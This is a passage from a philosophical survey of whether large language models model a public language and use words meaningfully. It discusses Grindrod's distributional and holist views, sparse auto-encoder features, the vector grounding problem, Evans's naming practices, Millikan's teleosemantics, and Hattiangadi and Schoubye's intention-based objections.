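Even if LLMs do not really interpret anything, Grindrod thinks the theory could still be a "how-possibly" explanation. For example, Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation shows how homeowners' preferences could divide a city, without explaining the history of any particular city. Similarly, a transformer might show that a system can handle language even if context affects every word.

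This would count against Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore's argument that communication would be impossible if every expression were context-sensitive. But it is only a start, because LLMs learn from far more text than anyone could read. Grindrod hopes researchers will learn more from "baby" language models, which they train on roughly as much language as a child hears.

Grindrod's examples come from BERT, which uses the words on both sides of a word to compute its vector. In GPT-style models, the vector depends only on the word itself and the words before it, so in "the bank of the river" the vector for "bank" can't reflect "river". The model has to combine the two at a later word. Grindrod sets this difference aside, but it makes it less clear that a word's interpretation should be sought in its own contextualised embedding.

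### LLMs as models of a public language

In *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2024) gives a more direct reason to think LLMs can teach us about language. He argues that they can be scientific models of a public language such as English. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2026.

Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that LLMs offer any linguistic insight. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any child hears. Noam Chomsky and his co-authors argue that children have innate limits on the languages they can learn, whereas an LLM could learn languages that are impossible for humans. Gabe Dupre argues that linguists should study competence, the knowledge in a speaker's mind, and that LLMs only learn patterns in performance, which is what people say and write. Performance can differ from competence. For example,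 "Had lunch at Franky's earlier" is an ordinary thing to say, but some linguists treat it as an exception to the grammar.

Grindrod accepts that these are good reasons to doubt that LLMs show how the mind processes language, but he replies that linguists also study language as something a community shares. Chomsky objects that public languages have arbitrary boundaries, since some German dialects are closer to Dutch than to other German dialects. But economists who study wages in the North of England also have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line around the region, and their work can still be scientific.

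On this view, a public language consists largely of conventions. Conventions belong to groups and show up in what people say and write, so a very large record of language use is a good place to look for them. An LLM also learns many facts from this record, but Grindrod's argument requires only that it learns the conventions.

To explain what it would take for an LLM to be a model, he uses the philosopher Michael Weisberg's idea of a construal, which is the modeller's interpretation of a model. Weisberg's example is a pair of equations that first described predators and prey in the Adriatic after the First World War. An economist later used the same equations for employment and wages, so the equations alone don't determine what they represent. A construal has four parts:

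- an assignment, which pairs parts of the model with parts of the target;
- a scope, which sets the aspects of the target that the model should cover;
- dynamical fidelity criteria, for how closely the model's output must match the target's;
- representational fidelity criteria, for how closely the model must match the way the target produces that output.

Grindrod wants an LLM's internal features to represent the conventions behind the texts people produce, not just which texts they produce. This is difficult because nobody designs these features or fully understands them. He replies that researchers can examine a network after training and use tests of grammar and comprehension to guide the design of the next one. For example, Christopher Manning and colleagues recovered grammatical relations between words from BERT's vectors. Finding where a network handles these relations is harder. In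 their study, the best single attention head identified 34.5% of them, compared with 26.3% for a crude baseline, although some heads did much better on particular relations. Grindrod expects that matching features to conventions will usually have to involve patterns across many parts of the network.

### Models of English or of the training data?

Csaba Veres argues that LLMs are only models of their training data. Grindrod replies that a model that only memorised its data would fail by engineers' own standards, since engineers test models on held-back text and use techniques that discourage memorisation. Grindrod imagines an "ultimate corpus" of every text that people could produce in a language, and describes the training data as a small sample of it. If the sample is representative, a model that generalises well should pick up the conventions behind both the sample and the corpus.

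A lot depends on that condition. Engineers usually test a model on text held back from the collection it was trained on, so success shows that the model generalises to more text of that kind, which may not be typical of English. Grindrod also counts the sound system among a language's conventions, and a model that learns only from text has little access to it. He could exclude sounds, but then the LLM would be a model of written English.

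*LLMs and meaning (again)*, a reply to Grindrod from HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, raises another objection. The nearness between words that a model learns will always differ in infinitely many cases from the nearness we intend, which leads to strange errors. This would be a serious problem if an LLM had to match the language exactly, but scientific models are usually approximate, so it matters more whether the errors affect the convention a researcher wants to study.

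In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, James Ladyman and Ryan Nefdt draw on the philosophy of science to defend a similar position. They argue that LLMs can capture the "modal structure" of language, roughly the pattern of what is possible or likely in it, without capturing the mechanisms that produce it. Kepler similarly described the planets' orbits accurately without describing the forces behind them. Unlike Grindrod, Ladyman and Nefdt don't first settle what a language is. They point out that people made good thermometers long before they had a good theory of temperature.

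They also dispute part of the sceptical case that Grindrod grants. Kallini and colleagues altered English sentences in increasingly unnatural ways and found that a small GPT-2 model had more trouble with the unnatural versions. This is evidence that at least one small LLM does not learn every language equally well.

The two papers differ most clearly over the training that follows next-word prediction. Ladyman and Nefdt answer Veres by pointing out that human feedback takes an LLM beyond its original corpus. Grindrod prefers to imagine LLMs without their commercial adjustments, because training a chatbot to sound friendly could distort how it represents English. His argument therefore applies better to models that linguists would build to study language than to the chatbots most people use.

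### Do word meanings have parts?

A metasemantic theory explains why words have the meanings they do. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether LLM technology suggests such a theory. He claims only that the assumptions about meaning built into LLMs are worth examining, even if they turn out to be wrong. With Porter and Hansen, he had argued that these assumptions are holistic, and he now defends that view against a challenge from research on the inner workings of LLMs.

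The challenge comes from sparse auto-encoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the activity inside an LLM. A sparse auto-encoder has a very large middle layer, but training penalises it for using many units at once, so single units often come to respond to something recognisable, called a "feature". Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. When they turned it up far enough, Claude talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge.

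A word's meaning may be a combination of features, an idea Grindrod calls the feature composition view. "King" might combine "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the context might remove "ferocious" from "lion" and add "cuddly". If this view were right, we could explain a word's meaning by its features, without its relations to other words.

Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that features need not be parts of meanings just because adding them together reproduces the LLM's activity. Suppose you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. You could rebuild many words from shared strips, but you would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

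Features can at least be interpreted, so Grindrod examines some real ones. For "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features are noticeably active. The strongest responds to forms of "grow", and the others respond to "-ing" endings, first-person contexts and verbs involving the body. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually tidy, but analysing "growing" mainly in terms of "grow" explains little about the word. In a random sample of 25 features from Google's Gemma 2 model, he found ones for salt, roofs, air conditioning and the keyword "namespace" in computer code.

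Adding more features doesn't help. Anthropic researchers went from an auto-encoder with 4,096 features to one with 34 million, far more than the number of words in English. Suppose a small auto-encoder has features for red, blue, green, circle and square. A larger one may replace these five with six less basic features, such as "red circle" and "blue square", because then only one has to be active at a time.

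Grindrod concludes that the feature composition view is not currently plausible. His evidence counts against the features that today's auto-encoders produce, but another method might find better candidates. He prefers to treat features as further items in the same network of similarities as words, which would preserve holism.

Grindrod sees one problem. The space is continuous, so there should be another feature between any two, and it is hard to see how a network could have infinitely many items. He replies that we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so the space of meanings must be at least partly discrete. This reply relies on our intuitions about meaning rather than on how LLMs work. It also fits awkwardly with the transformer theory, on which a polysemous word has infinitely many possible readings within a region of the space. He may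 not need the reply, because mathematicians can define similarity relations over infinitely many items.

### Inference as an alternative

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, also explain meaning in LLMs by relations within language, but they think the important relation is inference. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a sentence depends on which inferences a community accepts. If I tell you I have twenty dollars, you will normally infer that I can buy a twenty-dollar paperback, although this doesn't follow by logic alone. LLMs learn inferences like this from examples, without anyone programming the rules of logic into them.

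Arai and Tsugawa quote Grindrod's view that transformers keep the basic distributional approach, and reply that this approach is not enough to explain how LLMs behave. It might miss how antonyms differ, for example. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences and so tend to have similar vectors, but if the soup is hot, you can infer that it isn't cold. A theory based on similarity needs something more to explain that inference, whereas an inferentialist theory starts from such inferences.

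Their account of truth is less convincing. They point out that if every "Apples are red" in the training data became "Apples are rainbow-colored", a text-only LLM would probably repeat the new claim. So they suggest that truth for a chatbot depends on agreement with the people who rate its answers. But raters choose the answers they prefer, and they may prefer a pleasant falsehood. This feedback is also part of the training that Grindrod wants to leave out.

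Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that their theory fits LLMs imperfectly. Brandom's inferences hold between separate propositions, while an LLM works with continuous vectors, and it is unclear whether an LLM reasons in the sense Brandom requires. They also allow that their theory could count as an extension of distributional semantics. If so, it may be compatible with Grindrod's view, provided the vectors record which inferences people accept as well as which words are alike.

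## Whether language models use words meaningfully

An LLM could be a useful scientific model of English and still not mean anything by the words it produces. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod compares LLMs with two familiar examples. An ant crawling across a beach might happen to trace the shape of "Nero played while Rome burned", and a parrot might learn to make the right sounds, but neither would have said anything about Nero. Grindrod asks whether LLMs are like the ant and the parrot or like ordinary speakers, and he calls this the meaningful usage question.

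In a blog post for World Philosophy Day, Grindrod (2023) asks whether LLMs use words meaningfully, in the way a speaker does. He largely assumes that ChatGPT has no mental life, and asks whether it could still use words this way. He sets aside whether LLMs are intelligent, sentient or conscious, and warns that popular discussion conflates such questions with questions about belief, understanding and the use of words. A positive answer to his question would have to mean more than that ChatGPT produces English words, since a photocopy of a book also contains English words, but its meaning comes entirely from the original.

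Grindrod looks for an answer in metasemantics. A mental metasemantics explains how mental states, such as perceptions and memories, come to be about something. A linguistic metasemantics does the same for words and utterances. Most philosophers writing about LLMs had started with theories of mental states, but Grindrod thinks they should have started with theories of language.

### What a model can learn from text

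Sceptics often point out that LLMs only learn to predict words. Grindrod replies that the vectors they learn also work well in many other tasks that involve meaning, such as translation and distinguishing the senses of a word. He counts this as partial support for the distributional hypothesis, so describing the training task can't show that LLMs are insensitive to meaning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the sceptic's inference the "redescription fallacy" because it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

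HLRS objects that Grindrod's reply amounts to saying that the outputs must have meaning because they seem fine to us. That would be a bad argument, but Grindrod doesn't rely on it. He uses the success of the vectors only to block an argument for scepticism, and argues separately that LLMs use words meaningfully.

Another sceptical argument is that LLMs are trained only on plain text, which shows where words occur but doesn't label what they mean. Grindrod answers that statistical analysis often uncovers hidden variables behind the data, and that meanings could be among them. In Word2vec-style models, for example, the vector from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the vector from "king" to "queen". The vectors seem to capture something like gender, though nobody labelled it in the text.

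He also cites probing classifiers, small networks that researchers train to predict a property of a word from its vector. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors must contain information about that property. Ian Tenney and colleagues used this method on BERT and found information about parts of speech, the grouping of words into phrases, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing.

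A successful probe shows that the information is present in the LLM, but not that the LLM uses it. Millière and Buckner describe a stronger kind of test, in which researchers change the model's internal activity and see how its behavior changes. When Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is good evidence that LLMs use some of the grammar they pick up from text.

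None of this answers the objection that the models lack grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You would learn which symbols go together, but not what any of them stood for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how LLMs could avoid the same problem, since their vectors also come only from text.

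### Why theories of the mind give a negative verdict

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and it must have a suitable history of selection. The second condition comes from teleosemantics, which explains meaning by function. Frogs evolved to catch flies, so when a frog shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt, we can say that it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Without that function, the frog's response would not count as a mistake.

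Grindrod accepts their claim that LLMs meet the condition about information. ChatGPT is connected to Birmingham only through what people have written about the city, but he is himself connected to Aristotle only through texts and testimony. He sees the difficulty in selection, because pre-training rewards an LLM for predicting words, and he agrees with an earlier paper by the philosopher Patrick Butlin that this task is about relations within language. Grindrod imagines an LLM trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything, and it would probably still learn to predict the next word very well.

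Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly reply that chatbots go through further training. When people reward a model for true answers, they select internal states that carry accurate information about the world, which could give those states the right kind of function. Grindrod finds it odd that such a "relatively marginal" procedure could be what makes a model's words meaningful. GPT-3 was already impressive before any fine-tuning, and its abilities raised the question in the first place.

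The word "marginal" has become outdated since 2024. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord describes a "massive shift" from scaling up pre-training to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning afterwards. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came only from later training. A vendor's blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), reports that the company Cursor used more computing power to train Composer 1.5 after pre-training than to pre-train the base model.

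Grindrod could argue that fine-tuning can't be what made GPT-3's text meaningful, since GPT-3 wasn't fine-tuned, but this assumes that the text was meaningful, which the sceptic denies. He would do better to ask what the new training selects for. Rewarding a model for correct proofs or working code doesn't obviously give it states whose function is to track Birmingham.

Søgaard's objection in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) doesn't depend on how much training there is. If fine-tuning happened to leave a model's weights unchanged, the models before and after would be identical, yet on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view the later one might refer to things and the earlier one not. Søgaard finds this absurd, but Grindrod can't easily use the argument, because he also needs history to distinguish otherwise identical things, such as the ant's track and a sentence of the same shape that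 a person wrote in the sand.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have also strengthened their case. In an account of the final version of their paper, which came out in 2026, they say that fine-tuning has become "more and more central", and they suggest tentatively that word prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their best examples are board games. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from Othello games, and could then read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed this internal record of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So a prediction task can sometimes select for states that track something other than words. But no amount of text completely determines the state of a city in the way that a list of moves determines an Othello position.

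### Names and the people who use them

Grindrod turns to linguistic theories mainly because those are the theories that describe what an ordinary language user does. He also argues that speakers depend on a language that already exists, and can draw on it without knowing very much. In the 2023 blog post, for example, he says he doesn't know what makes something molybdenum, but when he uses the word he still talks about the same metal as chemists do, whereas a parrot that makes the same sound does not. The difference may lie partly in the linguistic community he belongs to.

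This can't be the whole explanation, since a pet parrot also gets its words from people. Saul Kripke's theory of names suggests another requirement. Your use of "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers links you to the people who first used the name for him, but each speaker must also intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Otherwise, if you named your dog "Castro", you would still be referring to the Cuban leader when you used the name for your dog. If reference always needs such an intention, and LLMs have no intentions, their names don't refer.

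Grindrod therefore turns to Gareth Evans, who thought Kripke's requirement was wrong. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, and it came to refer to the island even though he presumably meant to use it as others did. In his later work, Evans held that each name has a "naming practice", a body of information, some of which may be false, that a community associates with the thing named. Producers can recognise and interact with the thing, and they keep the practice up to date. Consumers, as everyone alive today is for the name "Aristotle", only take in the information that producers supply, but they still use the name in the full sense.

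Grindrod argues that LLMs are consumers. They store a great deal of information about the things people name, and can rephrase it and expand on it on request. Pre-trained models have also done well at identifying what kind of thing a name stands for. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for instance, the task is to label Barbara as a person, the UK as a place and the NHS as an organisation. Treating LLMs as consumers partly concedes the sceptic's point, because it means they depend on people who have dealt with the world directly.

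Evans himself thought that a speaker must show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many people and places share names. Grindrod drops this requirement and points to Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can help settle what a word referred to. Another criticism, made in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, is that the names LLMs produce don't belong to human chains of communication at all, though LLMs' outputs can still be true or false.

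The claim that LLMs are only ever consumers is also doubtful, because even text-only models seem able to introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have made out of typed characters. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the "novel reference problem". A model introducing a new name has no earlier speakers to depend on.

Grindrod's paper does not discuss models that take in images or control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière do, though not in Evans's terms. They point out that a camera or a robot body is not enough by itself, because a model may learn only patterns of pixels, or pass commands to a separate controller. But they treat systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics differently, because training connects what these systems see with what they do and whether it works. If such a robot could recognise a particular bridge, notice a new crack and report it under the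 bridge's name, and people updated their beliefs about the bridge as a result, the robot would seem to be a producer. Grindrod could accept this and limit his claim to models that learn only from text.

### Functions and the history of words

The other theory Grindrod applies, Ruth Millikan's, requires even less of the speaker. Millikan holds that words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers, which she calls their "stabilizing function". Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and people keep using them partly because they often do this. A particular sentence keeps this function even when nobody believes it, just as a heart that fails still has the function of pumping blood.

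Meaning requires more than a function. A bee's dance makes other bees fly to nectar because features of the dance correspond to where the nectar is. Millikan thinks sentences similarly correspond to possible states of the world, which gives them their truth conditions. The meaning of a particular use of a word depends on its history, and the speaker need not have any particular thought in mind.

Grindrod relies on teleosemantics here after arguing that it implies a negative answer about LLMs, but the two arguments concern the functions of different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière need the model's internal states to have functions involving the world, and Grindrod doubts that pre-training provides them. On Millikan's theory, the word "Birmingham" already has its function from generations of speakers, and an LLM only has to reproduce the word in the right way.

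Grindrod holds that a word is produced in the right way when its function helps to explain why it appears. This excludes the ant, whose track happens to match a sentence. He thinks it also excludes a simple bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before. After "New", such a model might produce "York" because "York" most often came next in its data. An LLM has analysed usage in far more depth, and Grindrod suggests that it has picked up the factors that led people to choose each word.

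HLRS doubts this contrast. It argues that if LLMs produce meaningful text, then bigram models should too, unless we can show that an LLM's hidden states represent meanings. Good output can't show this, and HLRS says that nobody has access to what the hidden states stand for. That last claim is too strong, given the experiments on grammatical number and Othello, but they cover only a small part of what an LLM would have to represent.

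A simpler problem is that the contrast between the bigram model and an LLM is one of degree. "York" often follows "New" because people have often wanted to talk about New York, so speakers' purposes help to explain the bigram model's output too. An LLM may capture much more of those purposes, but Grindrod would then have to say how much is enough, or accept that meaningful use comes in degrees. He does say that the idea needs further investigation, and that LLMs may meet the conditions in a "non-human way".

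### Do words need intentions?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the whole approach. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that LLMs lack such intentions. They don't name Grindrod as a target, but their argument would apply to both of his theories. Their paper is for *Communicating with AI*, as is Grindrod's chapter on holism.

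Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, and they naturally take her to be talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she meant, even though all her listeners understand her differently.

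They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous within one dialect. "There is something in the boot" could be about a shoe in Canadian English or a car in British English, and any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply. On their view, the speaker's intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that a thought about the animal, rather than the sports equipment, explains why Sita said "bat".

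Grindrod could reply in two ways. Emma Borg, his co-author on questions under discussion, has argued that intentions may be necessary to establish a convention without being necessary for every later user. Millikan's theory can also connect a word with a language without an intention, since an LLM's words descend from English texts. This second reply works less well for "boot", because the model has learned from both British and Canadian writers.

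The bat example counts against Michaelson's proposal, because the conversation would probably continue as if Sita had meant the sports equipment. But Sita does have an intention, so the example shows that an intention can outweigh other evidence of what a speaker meant, and leaves open what happens when there is no intention. Intentions may play a part when speakers have them, but may not be necessary. Karen Lewis has suggested something similar about words like "that".

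Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against attributing intentions to LLMs is uneven. They point out that "bat" enters a model as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the token embedding, but not of the contextualised embeddings that follow. Their better argument is that the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its design is specific to language. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English but completely different meanings. An LLM trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English.

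This resembles Grindrod's own example of the artificial language, and it poses a problem for his use of Millikan. If training on words with other functions, or none, could produce the same weights, then the model hasn't distinguished the functions of words from the patterns those functions leave in text. Grindrod can reply that the history would still be different, and that on Millikan's theory history determines a word's meaning. But he would have to rely less on the claim that an LLM has worked out why people use the words they do.

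Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, you assume "bat" means the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant and true. They call this "ersatz meaning". You treat the sentence as if a competent speaker had written it, and often gain knowledge by doing so. Grindrod thinks the meaning is really there, so he disagrees with them about what makes the answer meaningful, though he can agree about how useful it is.

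Grindrod concedes that words like "that" are a difficulty for his view. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines what "that" refers to. Those who disagree usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what stands out in the surroundings, and an LLM has little or no access to these either. The problem may extend beyond "that", since Hattiangadi and Schoubye find similar gaps with pronouns and words like "tall". If context affects almost every word, as it does on Grindrod's transformer theory, he can't treat "that" as an isolated exception.

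He ends with a suggestion based on work by Michaelson and Ethan Nowak. In an example from David Kaplan, a speaker says "that" while pointing, without looking, at a spot behind him where a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used to hang. Someone has replaced it with a picture of the politician Spiro Agnew. On Michaelson and Nowak's view, "that" can have more than one meaning here, one from the speaker's intention and another from the gesture. Grindrod proposes that communicative intentions may likewise be "one route to meaning", and that the words LLMs produce get their meaning in another way.

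An LLM that writes "that", however, usually has neither the intention nor the gesture that Kaplan's speaker has, so the surrounding text would have to determine what the word refers to. Often it can, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where the words alone don't settle who was wearing the glasses or whose they were.
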